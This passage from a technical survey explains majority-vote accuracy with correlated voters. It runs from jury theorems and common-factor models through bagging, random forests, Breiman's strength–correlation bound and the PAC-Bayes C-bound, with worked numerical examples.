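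Statisticians and political scientists studied the same problem in juries. In 1989 Philip Boland, Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong analysed groups with a leader, in which each other member's vote has a correlation r with the leader's and votes are otherwise independent. If everyone's accuracy is p, a follower is right with probability p(1 − r) when the leader is wrong. With p = 70% and r = 0.2, followers are still right 56% of the time when the leader is wrong, so a large enough group almost always overrules the leader's mistakes. With r = 0.3 the figure is 49%, and a large enough group almost always repeats them. The vote error of a very large group therefore jumps from about 0% to about 30% as r passes 0.286, because followers become more likely to be wrong than right when the leader is wrong.

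In *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (working paper 1991, journal article 1992), Ladha proved that a majority still does better than a single voter if the average correlation between votes is low enough. Very large groups can even recover Condorcet's certainty. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, showed that a suitable voting rule approaches the right answer as the group grows, as long as the average covariance between voters shrinks towards zero. This condition would hold if, for example, each person's mistakes were linked only to those of a few neighbours, but it fails if all voters share a source of error, such as the same misleading evidence. Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, extended the jury theorem to followers of unequal accuracy under an opinion leader, and derived a bound on how many voters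 such a group needs.

### A common factor and the error that remains

A model with a single hidden factor shows how much error can remain among unlimited voters. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use it for groups of language models, whose errors are strongly correlated, and similar models are common in the study of credit risk. On each question, every voter has a hidden score,

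Z = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ.

U is a random number that all voters share on that question, representing whatever makes it easy or hard for everybody. ξ is a random number specific to each voter. U, ξ and Z all follow the standard normal distribution. In this formula, ρ is the correlation between two voters' hidden scores, which is larger than the correlation between their errors.

A voter is wrong when Z falls below Φ⁻¹(e), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ. This threshold gives every voter an error rate of e. For e = 30%, it is −0.524.

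Once U has a known value u, only the voters' own random numbers differ, so their errors are independent. The probability that a voter is wrong, which is the difficulty of the question, is then

θ(u) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(e) − √ρ × u) / √(1 − ρ)).

This is above one half exactly when the expression inside Φ is positive, which happens when u is less than Φ⁻¹(e)/√ρ. An unlimited group is wrong on those questions and right on all others. Since U is standard normal, the vote error of an unlimited group is

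Φ(Φ⁻¹(e)/√ρ).

With a mean error of 30%, the formula gives the following results.

| Correlation of the hidden scores, ρ | Error correlation | Largest possible effective number of voters | Vote error of an unlimited group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | about 34 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | about 8 | 12.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | about 3 | 22.9% |

The effective number is a fair guide here. In the middle row, an unlimited group is equivalent to about eight independent voters. Its vote error is 12.0%, which falls between 12.6% for seven independent voters and 9.9% for nine, each with a 30% error rate. Turkmen and colleagues prove that, in this model, even the best possible way of combining all the answers has the same error limit as majority voting.

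The exact figures depend on the normal distribution of the hidden factor. Boland's group with r = 0.2 also has a mean error of 30%, and the error correlation between its followers is 0.04, slightly higher than in the first row of the table. Yet its vote error falls to zero as the group grows. The correlation determines how much the difficulty varies, but the remaining error depends on how many questions have a difficulty above one half.

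### The best and worst a vote can do

The models so far assume something about how mistakes arise. In *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003) instead considered all possible arrangements of mistakes among equally accurate voters and looked for the highest and lowest accuracy a majority vote could reach. The voters here are classifiers, which are programs that assign items to categories.

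The best arrangement, called the pattern of success, wastes as few correct votes as possible. The group gets as many questions right as it can, each by a single vote, and if it must get any wrong, every member is wrong on them. The worst arrangement, the pattern of failure, wastes as few wrong votes as possible, so the group's wrong answers win by a single vote and its right answers are unanimous.

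The limits follow from counting wrong votes. For an odd number m of voters, a question that the group wins by one vote has an error share of (m − 1)/(2m). If the mean error e is no larger than this, the group can fit all its mistakes into questions that it wins, and the vote error can be zero. Otherwise, let L be the share of questions that it loses unanimously. The wrong votes then add up to e = L + (1 − L)(m − 1)/(2m), and solving for L gives

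lowest vote error = 1 − 2m(1 − e)/(m + 1).

For the pattern of failure, each lost question has an error share of (m + 1)/(2m) and the others have none, so

highest vote error = 2me/(m + 1),

which is the maximum that Bax also found. Neither limit can pass 0% or 100%. For voters who are each wrong 40% of the time, they are as follows.

| Voters | Lowest vote error | Independent voters | Highest vote error |
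|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 35.2% | 60% |
| 5 | 0% | 31.7% | 66.7% |
| 11 | 0% | 24.7% | 73.3% |
| 101 | 0% | about 2% | 79.2% |

Voting can therefore work much better than it does with independent voters, particularly in small groups. Kuncheva and colleagues found that the largest improvement over the individual voters requires every pair to have the same negative dependence, so that when one voter is wrong, each of the others is more likely than usual to be right. If three voters are each wrong on a different third of the questions, their errors have a correlation of −0.5 and the majority is always right, whereas the majority of three independent voters with the same error rate is wrong 25.9% of the time.

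Negative correlation also raises the effective number of voters above the actual number. But because the variance of W cannot be negative, the average correlation ρ cannot be lower than −1/(m − 1), which is −0.5 for three voters and only −0.01 for 101.

However, the sign of the correlation isn't a reliable guide to the vote error. Suppose three voters are each wrong on half of the questions. In the pattern of success, exactly one voter is wrong on 75% of the questions and all three are wrong on the other 25%, so the vote error is 25%. In the pattern of failure, exactly two are wrong on 75% and nobody is wrong on the rest, so the vote error is 75%. In both patterns, every pair of voters is wrong together on 25% of the questions, so their error correlation is zero.

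Ruta and Gabrys (2002), in *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors*, also found that negatively correlated classifiers can beat independent ones, but considered them very unlikely in real problems. Eckhardt and Lee's formula explains why. If the voters come from a single population, their average correlation comes from the variance of the difficulty, which cannot be negative. Drawing more voters the same way can therefore produce negative correlation only by luck in a particular group.

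Voters produced in deliberately different ways might fail together less often than independent voters would. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that must use different methods, such as different programming languages or kinds of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the probability that two programs of different kinds both fail on an input is the product of their mean errors plus the covariance of the two functions. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than independent programs would. Suppose programs of one kind fail 2% of the time on half of the inputs and never on the rest, and programs of the other kind do the reverse. Each kind has a mean error of 1%, but two programs of different kinds never fail together.

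Ron and colleagues' experiment suggests that such methods are hard to find. Programs written in different languages by different agents still made the same mistake about the circle, presumably because they all had to solve the same difficult geometry. Random forests train each tree on a different random sample of the data, which lowers the correlation between the trees' errors but seldom makes it negative.

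## 1990 to 2001: Random forests and the trade between strength and correlation

Software engineers had to pay a team for every extra voter, but in machine learning an extra voter requires only computing time. A learning algorithm takes a training set, a collection of examples with known answers, and produces a classifier. Slightly changing the examples, or the random numbers the algorithm uses, produces a different classifier, and the two can vote.

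Hansen and Salamon applied this idea to neural networks in 1990. They made the networks differ by training each one on a different subset of the data, according to *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023). Kuncheva and Whitaker report that Hansen and Salamon, like Eckhardt and Lee, also considered how difficulty varies from one input to another.

### Bagging

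*Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) gave a general method for making many voters from one training set. Each voter trains on its own bootstrap sample, which is made by drawing N examples at random from a training set of N, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some examples appear several times in a sample, and about a third do not appear at all. The method trains about 50 voters this way and lets them decide by majority. Breiman shortened "bootstrap aggregating" to "bagging".

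His voters were decision trees. A decision tree classifies an item by a series of tests, such as whether a measurement exceeds some value, and the result of each test determines which test comes next. The learning algorithm builds the tree from the top, choosing at each point the test that best separates the training examples into their classes. Because a different choice near the top changes everything below it, a small change in the data can produce a very different tree.

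Breiman called such procedures unstable and showed that bagging depends on instability. Bagged trees made 6% to 43% fewer errors than a single tree on seven small data sets, and 19% to 77% fewer on four larger ones. Stable methods gain nothing. The nearest-neighbour method, for instance, classifies an item by looking up the most similar training examples. Resampling the data barely changes its answers, so the voters make almost the same mistakes. Bagging can do slight harm here because each voter learns from an imperfect copy of the data. Very large neural networks also gain much less from voting than trees do.

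The smallest gain was on a diabetes data set, where bagging lowered the error only from 25.3% to 23.9%. Breiman suspected that the data did not allow a much lower error. The best of 22 methods in an earlier comparison had reached only 22.3%.

### Averages cannot lose, but votes can

Bagging also works when the answer is a number, such as the price of a house. The ensemble then averages its members' answers. Averaging has a guarantee that voting lacks, which Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived in a few lines in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*.

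Suppose m members give the answers v₁, …, vₘ to a question whose true answer is y, and let v̄ be the average of their answers. Member i misses the truth by vᵢ − y, which is the sum of vᵢ − v̄ and v̄ − y. Squaring gives

(vᵢ − y)² = (vᵢ − v̄)² + 2(vᵢ − v̄)(v̄ − y) + (v̄ − y)².

Now average this over the members. The middle term disappears, because deviations from an average sum to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

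(v̄ − y)² = average of (vᵢ − y)² − average of (vᵢ − v̄)².

The ensemble's squared error is the members' mean squared error minus their spread, which Krogh and Vedelsby called the ambiguity. If the true answer is 10 and three members answer 8, 11 and 14, their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, with a mean of 7. The average answer is 11, so the spread is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6, and the ensemble's squared error is 7 − 6 = 1.

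A spread cannot be negative, so the average is never worse than its typical member on any question, and it is better whenever the members disagree. The spread doesn't depend on y, so you can measure it without knowing the answers.

Krogh and Vedelsby wrote, "We want the networks to disagree!", but their way of increasing disagreement also made the networks less accurate. When they trained five networks on 200 examples and withheld a different 40 from each, the ensemble's error was the same as when they withheld none. In their other experiments, withholding examples sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

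A majority vote has no such guarantee, because it does worse than its average member on questions that most voters get wrong. Breiman noted in 1996 that bagging can turn good classifiers into nearly optimal ones but makes poor ones worse. Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, traced the difference to how error is measured. A measure is convex if the error of an average answer is never larger than the average of the errors. Squared error is convex, as is cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers, but counting answers as right or wrong is not. Mattei and Garreau proved that if the measure is convex and the members are interchangeable, adding members never raises an ensemble's expected error.

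They tested this on neural networks that distinguished melanomas from harmless skin growths in photographs. As the ensemble grew, its cross-entropy fell steadily, but its accuracy showed no clear trend. Accuracy rose on the images that an infinitely large ensemble would classify correctly and fell on the others, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *"Good" and "Bad" Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, found the closest counterpart to the squared-error identity for votes between two options:

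vote error = mean error − good diversity + bad diversity.

Good diversity is the share of voters who dissent on questions that the vote gets right, averaged over all questions, with zero for the questions it gets wrong. Bad diversity is the same average for questions that the vote gets wrong. They are, respectively, the gain and loss from rounding the error share W to 0 or 1. For three voters with a mean error of 40%, the best arrangement has 30% good diversity and no bad diversity, which gives the earlier lower limit of 10%. The worst has 20% bad diversity and no good diversity, which gives the upper limit of 60%.

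Unlike Krogh and Vedelsby's spread, these two quantities depend on the right answers. When three voters split two to one, the vote beats its average member if the two are right and does worse if the one is right, and you can't tell which from the votes alone. Wood and colleagues proved that, whatever rule combines the answers, no formula based on the answers alone can give the difference between the mean error and the ensemble's error rate.

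This makes it hard to design an ensemble by maximising some measure of disagreement. Even a measure that uses the right answers may be a poor guide. Kuncheva and Whitaker tested ten measures of diversity, all calculated from records of which classifiers were right on each question. They built 14,700 teams of three classifiers from breast cancer data and calculated how much each team's vote improved on its best member. None of the measures had a rank correlation above 0.38 with this improvement, and Kuncheva and Whitaker concluded that the measures had no useful predictive value in this experiment.

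Durrant and Lim (2020), in *A Diversity-aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy*, had much more success with one of the ten, the error correlation. They used it to set the dispersion of a Pólya–Eggenberger distribution, which describes the number of wrong votes when some questions are harder than others, instead of comparing it directly with the vote's accuracy. This predicted the vote's accuracy "ridiculously well", whatever kind of classifier did the voting. The three-voter examples showed that the mean error and the error correlation do not determine the vote error in principle, but Durrant and Lim's result suggests that they are usually enough in real ensembles because the error share W has a fairly regular distribution.

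### Breiman's bound

In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) derived an upper limit on the error of the vote from the same two quantities, the accuracy of the voters and the correlation between them. A random forest makes the random choices for each tree, such as its bootstrap sample, independently of the other trees and by the same procedure.

As the forest grows, the share of trees that give a particular answer to a question approaches the probability that a newly grown tree would give it. The error of the vote therefore approaches the proportion of questions on which some wrong answer is more probable than the right one. This is the limit that Eckhardt and Lee's model implies for programs, extended to more than two options. Breiman concluded that adding trees does not make a forest overfit, that is, fit the peculiarities of the training data at the expense of accuracy on new cases.

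The forest's margin on a question, M, is the share of votes for the right answer minus the share for the most popular wrong answer. The vote fails when M is zero or negative. Breiman defined the forest's strength, s, as the average of M over the questions. With two options, M equals 1 − 2W, where W is the share of wrong votes, so the strength is one minus twice the trees' mean error. If the trees are wrong 30% of the time on average, the forest's strength is 0.4.

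A forest with a positive strength is wrong only on questions where M lies at least s below its average. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often that can happen. For any quantity, the probability of landing at least a distance t from the average is at most the variance divided by t². Taking t = s gives

vote error ≤ Var(M)/s².

The variance of M can be expressed in terms of the individual trees. On each question, a tree gets a score r of 1 if it is right, −1 if it chooses the forest's most popular wrong answer, and 0 if it chooses any other wrong answer. M is the average of r over the trees, so M² is the average of r × r′, where r and r′ are the scores of two trees drawn independently. The variance of M is therefore the average covariance between the scores of two trees.

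A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. If ρ is the average correlation between two trees' scores, with pairs weighted by their standard deviations, then

Var(M) = ρ × (average standard deviation of r)².

The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the last factor is at most the average variance of r. Since r² is never more than 1, that variance is at most 1 − s². Putting the pieces together gives Breiman's bound:

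vote error ≤ ρ(1 − s²)/s².

With two options, ρ is the error correlation. If the trees are also equally accurate, with error rate p, then 1 − s² equals 4p(1 − p) and the variance of M is exactly 4ρp(1 − p). This is four times the variance of W in an unlimited group of correlated voters, because any change in W changes M by twice as much.

For a mean error of 30%, s² is 0.16 and 1 − s² is 0.84, so the bound is 5.25ρ. It reaches 100% at a correlation of about 0.19 and is uninformative above that. It is below the 30% error of a single tree only if the correlation is under 0.057. The common-factor model described earlier shows how far the bound can be above the actual error.

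| Error correlation | Breiman's bound | Vote error of an unlimited group in the common-factor model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.029 | 15% | 1.0% |
| 0.119 | 62% | 12.0% |
| 0.318 | over 100% | 22.9% |

The gap arises partly because Chebyshev's inequality has to hold for every possible distribution. It also counts questions on which the margin is far above average, even though the forest answers these correctly. Later theorists reduced the bound by using a one-sided inequality. Breiman expected the bound to be loose and used it as a guide. He recommended looking at the ratio ρ/s², where smaller is better. If a change to the trees lowers the strength from 0.4 to 0.3, the correlation has to fall by about 44% to keep the ratio the same.

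Breiman obtained a much sharper result for forests that average numbers. If the trees' answers are correct on average, the forest's squared error is at most the trees' mean squared error multiplied by the correlation between their errors. On the Boston housing data, the trees had a mean squared error of 26.3 and a correlation of 0.45. The product is 11.8, and Breiman estimated the forest's error at 11.6. On an artificial data set, the product and the forest's error were both 6.3.

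### Choosing features at random

Bagged trees can be similar even though they are trained on different samples. If one feature separates the classes much better than the others, nearly every tree will test it first, and the trees will then make similar mistakes. A random forest prevents this by letting the algorithm choose, at each test, only among a few randomly selected features. Breiman tried selecting one feature, and also log₂ M + 1 features, rounded down, where M is now the number of features in the data. For 60 features, the formula gives six.

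Making a tree choose among a few random features lowers the correlation between trees, but the tree must often use a poor feature, so its strength falls too. The loss can be small. In the simulations of *Exogenous Randomness Empowering Random Forests* (2024), restricting the features let uninformative ones into the upper levels of the trees, so two trees shared fewer tests. The correlation between trees fell, and their systematic error did not always rise.

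Breiman measured both quantities without a separate test set. Each bootstrap sample leaves out about a third of the examples, so he could test each tree on the examples it had not seen. He called the results out-of-bag estimates. On sonar data with 60 features and 208 examples, he varied the number of features per split from 1 to 50 and grew 400,000 trees in all. Strength stopped rising at about four features, while the correlation kept rising. The forest's error fell slightly until between four and eight features, then gradually increased.

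On breast cancer data, strength hardly changed as Breiman added features, so the error was lowest with a single feature, a random combination of three measurements. On a larger set of satellite images, both strength and correlation rose slowly and the error fell a little. Breiman conjectured that strength keeps growing for longer on large and complex data sets, which makes it worthwhile to consider more features.

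Bernard, Heutte and Adam (2010), in *A Study of Strength and Correlation in Random Forests*, also found that in forests of different sizes, error tends to fall when strength rises and correlation falls at the same time. How many features to use still depends on the data. In simulations reported in *Feature Bagging Provides Stability* (2026), the pattern of error depended on whether the useful information was in a few features or spread across many.

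### One tree against the forest

The table compares Breiman's results from 1996 and 2001. The single tree of 1996 had access to all the features, and Breiman pruned it by cutting back branches that probably fit noise. The forests of 2001 had 100 unpruned trees, and the column for their average tree shows the mean error of the individual trees.

| Data set (number of options) | Single tree, 1996 | Vote of 50 bagged trees, 1996 | Average tree in the forest, 2001 | Vote of the forest, 2001 |
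|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters (26) | 12.6% | 6.4% | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| Vowel sounds (11) | not tested | not tested | 30.4% | 3.4% |
| Satellite images (6) | 14.8% | 10.3% | 17.2% | 8.6% |
| Glass (6) | 30.4% | 23.6% | 36.9% | 20.6% |
| Breast cancer (2) | 5.9% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 2.9% |
| Diabetes (2) | 25.3% | 23.9% | 33.1% | 24.2% |

In every row with results from both years, the forest's average tree is worse than the single tree of 1996. On all of these data sets except diabetes, the forest's vote still beats the vote of the bagged trees. The trees got worse both because of the random features and because Breiman stopped pruning them. But the comparison shows that a group's vote can improve while its members get worse, as long as their mistakes become less alike.

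The largest gains in the table are on questions with many options. When a tree misreads a letter, it can choose any of the 25 wrong letters, so the wrong votes are split among them. The gain can also be large with only two options. On an artificial data set called Twonorm, the average tree was wrong 24.7% of the time and the forest 3.9%.

Weaker but less similar voters need a larger group to show their advantage. Wood and colleagues compared bagging with random forests on images of handwritten digits. The forest did worse with few trees but overtook bagging as the number of trees grew. This fits the formula for the variance of W, in which the part that shrinks as the group grows is larger for weak voters and matters most in small groups.

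The main rival to Breiman's random forest was AdaBoost, which trains each new tree with extra weight on the examples that the previous trees got wrong. This is meant to make the trees' mistakes differ. AdaBoost's errors were similar to the forest's, at 3.4% on the letters data, 4.1% on vowels and 22.0% on glass. The two methods differed much more when Breiman gave 5% of the training examples a wrong label. On the breast cancer data, AdaBoost's error rose by 43%, compared with 2% for the random forest. He explained that AdaBoost keeps increasing the weight of the mislabelled examples because the trees' predictions keep failing to match the wrong labels.

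The extreme case of weak voters in Breiman's paper is an artificial problem with ten classes and 1,000 features, none of which predicts the class well by itself. The best possible classifier would be wrong 1.0% of the time, and random guessing would be wrong 90%.

| Features considered per test | Mean error of the trees | Strength | Correlation | Vote error of the forest | Breiman's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
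| 1 | 80% | 0.069 | 0.012 | 10.7% | 251% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.22 | 0.045 | 3.0% | 88% |
| 25 | 60% | 0.28 | 0.065 | 2.8% | 76% |

With one feature per test, the trees are only slightly better than guessing, but they are almost uncorrelated. After 2,500 trees, the forest misclassified 10.7% of the test examples and was still improving. Considering more features per test raised the correlation more than fivefold and the strength fourfold. The ratio ρ/s² nevertheless fell from 2.5 to 0.83 because strength is squared. The bound ranks the three forests correctly, but even its lowest value is about 27 times the error Breiman measured.

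## 2002 to 2015: Bounding the vote's error with the variance

Breiman's bound combines the strength of the trees with the correlation between them. Many learning theorists of the time relied on a simpler bound that uses only the mean error of the voters. A majority vote's error is at most twice that mean.

This follows from Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative, the proportion of cases in which it reaches a value a is at most its average divided by a. In a class with an average score of 10, for example, no more than half the pupils can have 20 or more. The error share W is never negative, and its average over the questions is the mean error e. The vote is wrong on a question only if W is at least one half, so setting a to ½ gives

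vote error ≤ 2e.

*How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) traces this result to a 1998 paper by McAllester, who founded PAC-Bayesian theory. That theory takes the voters' errors on a sample of examples and gives an upper limit on their mean error on new ones, which holds for every choice of voting weights at once. Doubling the limit turns it into a guarantee for the weighted vote. (In a weighted vote, W is the total weight of the wrong voters, and everything below holds for it unchanged.)

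A vote's error can reach twice the mean error of its voters. If two voters each miss a different 20% of the questions, the vote ties on 40% of them, and ties count as errors. With an odd number of voters there are no ties, but in the worst case that Bax described, the vote's error gets arbitrarily close to twice the mean as the group grows. So no smaller multiple of the mean error can bound the vote's error for every group.

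The multiple can be smaller if more is known about the votes. Suppose that whenever the majority is wrong, at least 80% of the voters are wrong. Then a can be 0.8 instead of ½, and the vote error is at most 1.25e. Germain and colleagues mention a 2002 proof that brings the multiple close to one in some circumstances.

Doubling the mean error gives a reasonable limit on the vote's error when voters are strong. If they are wrong 1% of the time, their vote is wrong at most 2% of the time. But the limit is always larger than the mean error, so it can never show that voting helps. It is almost useless for weak voters. If the same 49 out of 100 voters are wrong on every question, the vote is always right, yet the limit is 98%. Another group with the same mean error might split evenly on 98% of the questions and all be right on the rest. Its vote error is 98% if ties count as errors. A formula that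 uses only the mean error gives the same limit for both groups.

### The one-sided inequality

These two groups differ in the variance of W. The variance is zero when 49% of the voters are wrong on every question, and about 0.005 when W is one half on 98% of the questions and zero on the others. In 2006, *PAC-Bayes Bounds for the Risk of the Majority Vote*, by Lacasse, Laviolette and colleagues, used the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality to derive an upper bound on the vote's error from the mean and variance of W.

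Let V be the variance of W, and let a = ½ − e be the distance from the mean error to one half. The mean error has to be below one half, so that a is positive. The vote is wrong only when W − e is at least a. Adding a positive number b to both sides and squaring shows that (W − e + b)² is then at least (a + b)². The average of (W − e + b)² is V + b², because W − e averages zero and the cross term disappears. Markov's inequality therefore gives

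vote error ≤ (V + b²)/(a + b)².

This holds for every positive b, so we can pick the b that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is V/a. Substituting it gives

vote error ≤ V/(V + (½ − e)²).

Theorists now call this the C-bound. For the group in which 49% are wrong on every question, V is zero and so is the bound, which matches the vote's actual error rate of zero.

Breiman's use of the two-sided inequality gives the bound B = V/(½ − e)². The C-bound equals B/(1 + B), so it is always smaller and never exceeds 100%. For trees with a mean error of 30% and the three correlations in the earlier comparison, the C-bound is 13%, 38% and 63%, while Breiman's bound was 15%, 62% and over 100%. The C-bound is still far above the vote errors in the common-factor model, the highest of which was 22.9%. Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms*, credit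 Breiman with introducing the C-bound, but Lacasse and colleagues point out that his version grows without limit as the mean error approaches one half.

The variance is an average covariance between two voters, as in Breiman's bound, so the C-bound is small when the mean error is well below one half and the voters' mistakes rarely coincide.

### Disagreement can replace the variance

Measuring V directly requires the right answer to every question. With two possible answers, most of that work is unnecessary, because disagreement can stand in for the variance. Disagreement, d, is the probability that two voters drawn at random give different answers to the same question. (The same voter may come up twice, and then the two answers agree.) On a question with error share W, this happens when one of the two is wrong and the other right, which has probability 2W(1 − W). Averaging over the questions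 gives

d = 2e − 2(V + e²),

since the average of W² is V + e². Solving for V and substituting it into the C-bound gives

vote error ≤ 1 − (1 − 2e)²/(1 − 2d).

For a fixed mean error, more disagreement lowers the bound. If the voters are wrong 20% of the time on average, the largest possible disagreement is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. That happens when exactly a fifth of the voters are wrong on every question, and the bound is then zero.

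You can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers. If one radiologist calls an X-ray normal and another calls it abnormal, they disagree whichever is right. In the formula, exchanging W and 1 − W leaves 2W(1 − W) unchanged. A hospital could therefore estimate d from thousands of X-rays without a confirmed diagnosis and use the confirmed cases only for the mean error. This is consistent with the proof by Wood and colleagues that the voters' answers alone are not enough to work out how much a vote gains, because the mean error still depends on the right answers.

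The replacement works only for two options. With three or more, two voters can both be wrong and still disagree, so disagreement no longer determines the variance of W. The form of the C-bound that uses V remains valid, because the vote is still wrong only when at least half the voters are.

### The three voters again

The four arrangements of three voters with a mean error of 20% show how the two limits compare. The last column gives another limit, the sum of the mean error and the disagreement.

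| Where the mistakes fall | Vote error | Disagreement d | Twice the mean error | C-bound | e + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on different questions | 0% | 26.7% | 40% | 22.9% | 46.7% |
| Independently | 10.4% | 21.3% | 40% | 37.2% | 41.3% |
| Two voters on each of three questions | 30% | 13.3% | 40% | 50.9% | 33.3% |
| All on the same two questions | 20% | 0% | 40% | 64.0% | 20.0% |

The C-bound is above 20% in every row, so it does not show that voting helps, even in the two arrangements where it does. Three voters are too few for the variance to be small. With independent voters who are each wrong 20% of the time, the C-bound drops below 20% only when there are at least eight.

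In the lower two rows the C-bound is worse than doubling the mean error. Rearranging the formula shows that it is below 2e exactly when the disagreement d is greater than the mean error e. Germain and colleagues proved that when d is at least e, the C-bound is also the best possible limit, in the sense that some vote with the same mean and variance reaches it.

An example shows why no smaller limit can work for the first row of the table. In it, 18 voters answer 35 questions. On 8 questions nine voters are wrong, so the vote ties, and on the other 27 only two are wrong. The mean error is 126 wrong answers out of 630, or 20%, and the variance of W is 0.027, both the same as for the three voters who never share a mistake. The vote of those three is always right, while the vote of the 18 fails on the 8 tied questions, an error of 22.9%, which is exactly the C-bound.

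If disagreement is smaller than the mean error, the best limit on the vote's error is e + d. The quantity W + 2W(1 − W) averages e + d over the questions. It is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever W is between one half and 1, because subtracting 1 from it leaves (2W − 1)(1 − W), which is not negative in that range. The share of questions on which W reaches one half therefore cannot exceed e + d. Votes in which W is always 0, one half or 1 reach this limit too. Identical voters are the simplest case, since their disagreement is zero and their vote error equals their mean error.

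Applying Markov's inequality to W² instead of W limits the vote's error to four times the joint error. This limit has a simpler formula than the C-bound but is never smaller. Viallard and colleagues showed that when disagreement is at least as large as the mean error, the C-bound is the smallest of the three limits, followed by four times the joint error and then twice the mean error. Otherwise, twice the mean error is the smallest and four times the joint error is the largest.

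### How accurate and how different the voters must be

In a very large group of equally weighted voters, the variance of W approaches ρe(1 − e), where ρ is the error correlation. Putting this into the C-bound gives

vote error ≤ ρe(1 − e)/(ρe(1 − e) + (½ − e)²).

The bound proves that the vote beats its average member if the right-hand side is below e. Cancelling e and collecting the terms with ρ turns that condition into

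ρ < ((½ − e)/(1 − e))².

The table gives this threshold for three mean errors, along with the C-bound at several correlations.

| Mean error | C-bound at ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | Largest ρ at which the C-bound shows a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 10.1% | 22.0% | about 0.20 |
| 30% | 5.0% | 20.8% | 51.2% | 72.4% | about 0.08 |
| 45% | 49.7% | 83.2% | 95.2% | 98.0% | about 0.008 |

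The bound shows a gain for weak voters only if they are almost uncorrelated. Voters who are wrong 10% of the time can have a correlation of nearly 0.2 before the gain disappears, but for voters who are wrong 45% of the time the limit is 0.008. At that error rate, W averages only five percentage points below one half, so small differences in difficulty between the questions are enough to push it above one half.

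Voting may still help above these thresholds, which only limit what can be proved from the bound. In the common-factor model with a mean error of 30%, a group of unlimited size beats its average member at every correlation below 1, but the C-bound guarantees this only up to a correlation of 0.08, and Breiman's bound only up to 0.057.

Knight and Leveson's 27 programs had a very low mean error, about 700 failures per million inputs. For a vote of all 27, the C-bound is much lower, about 150 per million. For a vote of three, the bound is about 970 per million, which is higher than the average program's error, although the average trio failed on only 37 per million.

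At a mean error of one half, the C-bound is 100% unless the variance is zero. Above one half the bound no longer applies, but the formula still produces a number, which can be far too low. For 10,000 independent voters who are each wrong 60% of the time, it gives about 0.2%, while their vote is almost always wrong. The derivation fails because ½ − e is negative in this range, but the formula squares that term, so its sign doesn't affect the result.

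### What the variance leaves out

For independent voters, the C-bound leads to a simple rule. The variance of their margin is at most 1/m, where m is the number of voters, and the average of the squared margin is at least (1 − 2e)². Germain and colleagues conclude that

vote error ≤ 1/(m(1 − 2e)²).

For any mean error below one half, the right-hand side goes to zero as the group grows, but slowly. With voters who are right 55% of the time, (1 − 2e)² is 0.01, so the rule guarantees a vote error of 1% only with 10,000 voters, though about 540 are enough, as the section on Condorcet showed. Using the C-bound itself instead of the simplified rule lowers the 10,000 only to about 9,800.

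The gap widens as the target gets stricter. For a vote error of one in a million, the rule requires 100 million voters, but about 2,300 independent voters are enough. Each tenfold reduction in the target error multiplies the rule's group size by ten but adds a roughly constant number to the independent voters actually needed.

The cause is the shape of the distribution of W. With many independent voters, W is close to normally distributed, so values far from its average are extremely rare. The variance alone doesn't determine that shape. Another distribution with the same variance could put 1% of the questions exactly at one half and nearly all the rest in one place, as in the example with 18 voters, and the C-bound has to hold for that distribution too.

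Higher powers of the deviation from the average carry more information about such extreme cases. For independent voters, the average of (W − e)⁴ is about 3V². Applying Markov's inequality to the fourth power then reduces the number of voters required from 10,000 to about 1,700. Lacasse and colleagues suggested using higher powers for votes whose disagreement is close to one half, but warned that they are harder to estimate reliably from a sample.

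The rule gives larger numbers but depends on a weaker assumption. It holds as long as the mistakes are uncorrelated pair by pair, even if they are not independent in larger groups. The results for fully independent voters can fail when only this weaker assumption holds, as they do in the pattern with three voters who are each wrong half the time.

### The bound as an indicator

A loose bound can still be useful if it rises and falls with the vote error. Lacasse and colleagues tested this on eleven two-class data sets, using AdaBoost with decision stumps (decision trees with a single test) as the voters. They trained on half of each data set and measured everything on the other half.

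The vote error was almost always lower than the mean error, but it showed no clear relationship with either the mean error or the variance. Its relationship with the C-bound, however, was nearly linear. Germain and colleagues repeated the experiment, stopping AdaBoost every five rounds up to 100, which gave 20 different votes for each data set. They also tested disagreement and found that it, too, was a poor indicator of the vote error by itself.

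None of these quantities is enough alone, because AdaBoost's votes usually have a mean error and a disagreement close to one half, where a small change in either can change the C-bound a lot. With a mean error of 45% and a disagreement of 49%, the C-bound is 50%. It falls to 17% if disagreement rises to 49.4%, or to 28% if the mean error falls to 44% instead. This sensitivity also makes the bound hard to estimate from limited data.

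In these experiments, the bound and the vote error came from the same labelled questions, so the straight line does not show that the bound predicts errors on new ones. Germain and colleagues came closer to testing that in another experiment, where they ran AdaBoost for 1,000 rounds on 17 data sets with at most 400 training examples each. They compared ways of choosing which round's vote to keep, including keeping the one with the lowest C-bound on the training examples. The table gives each method's test error, averaged over the 17 data sets. Its last column gives the probability, according to their statistical test, that the C-bound is the better way to choose.

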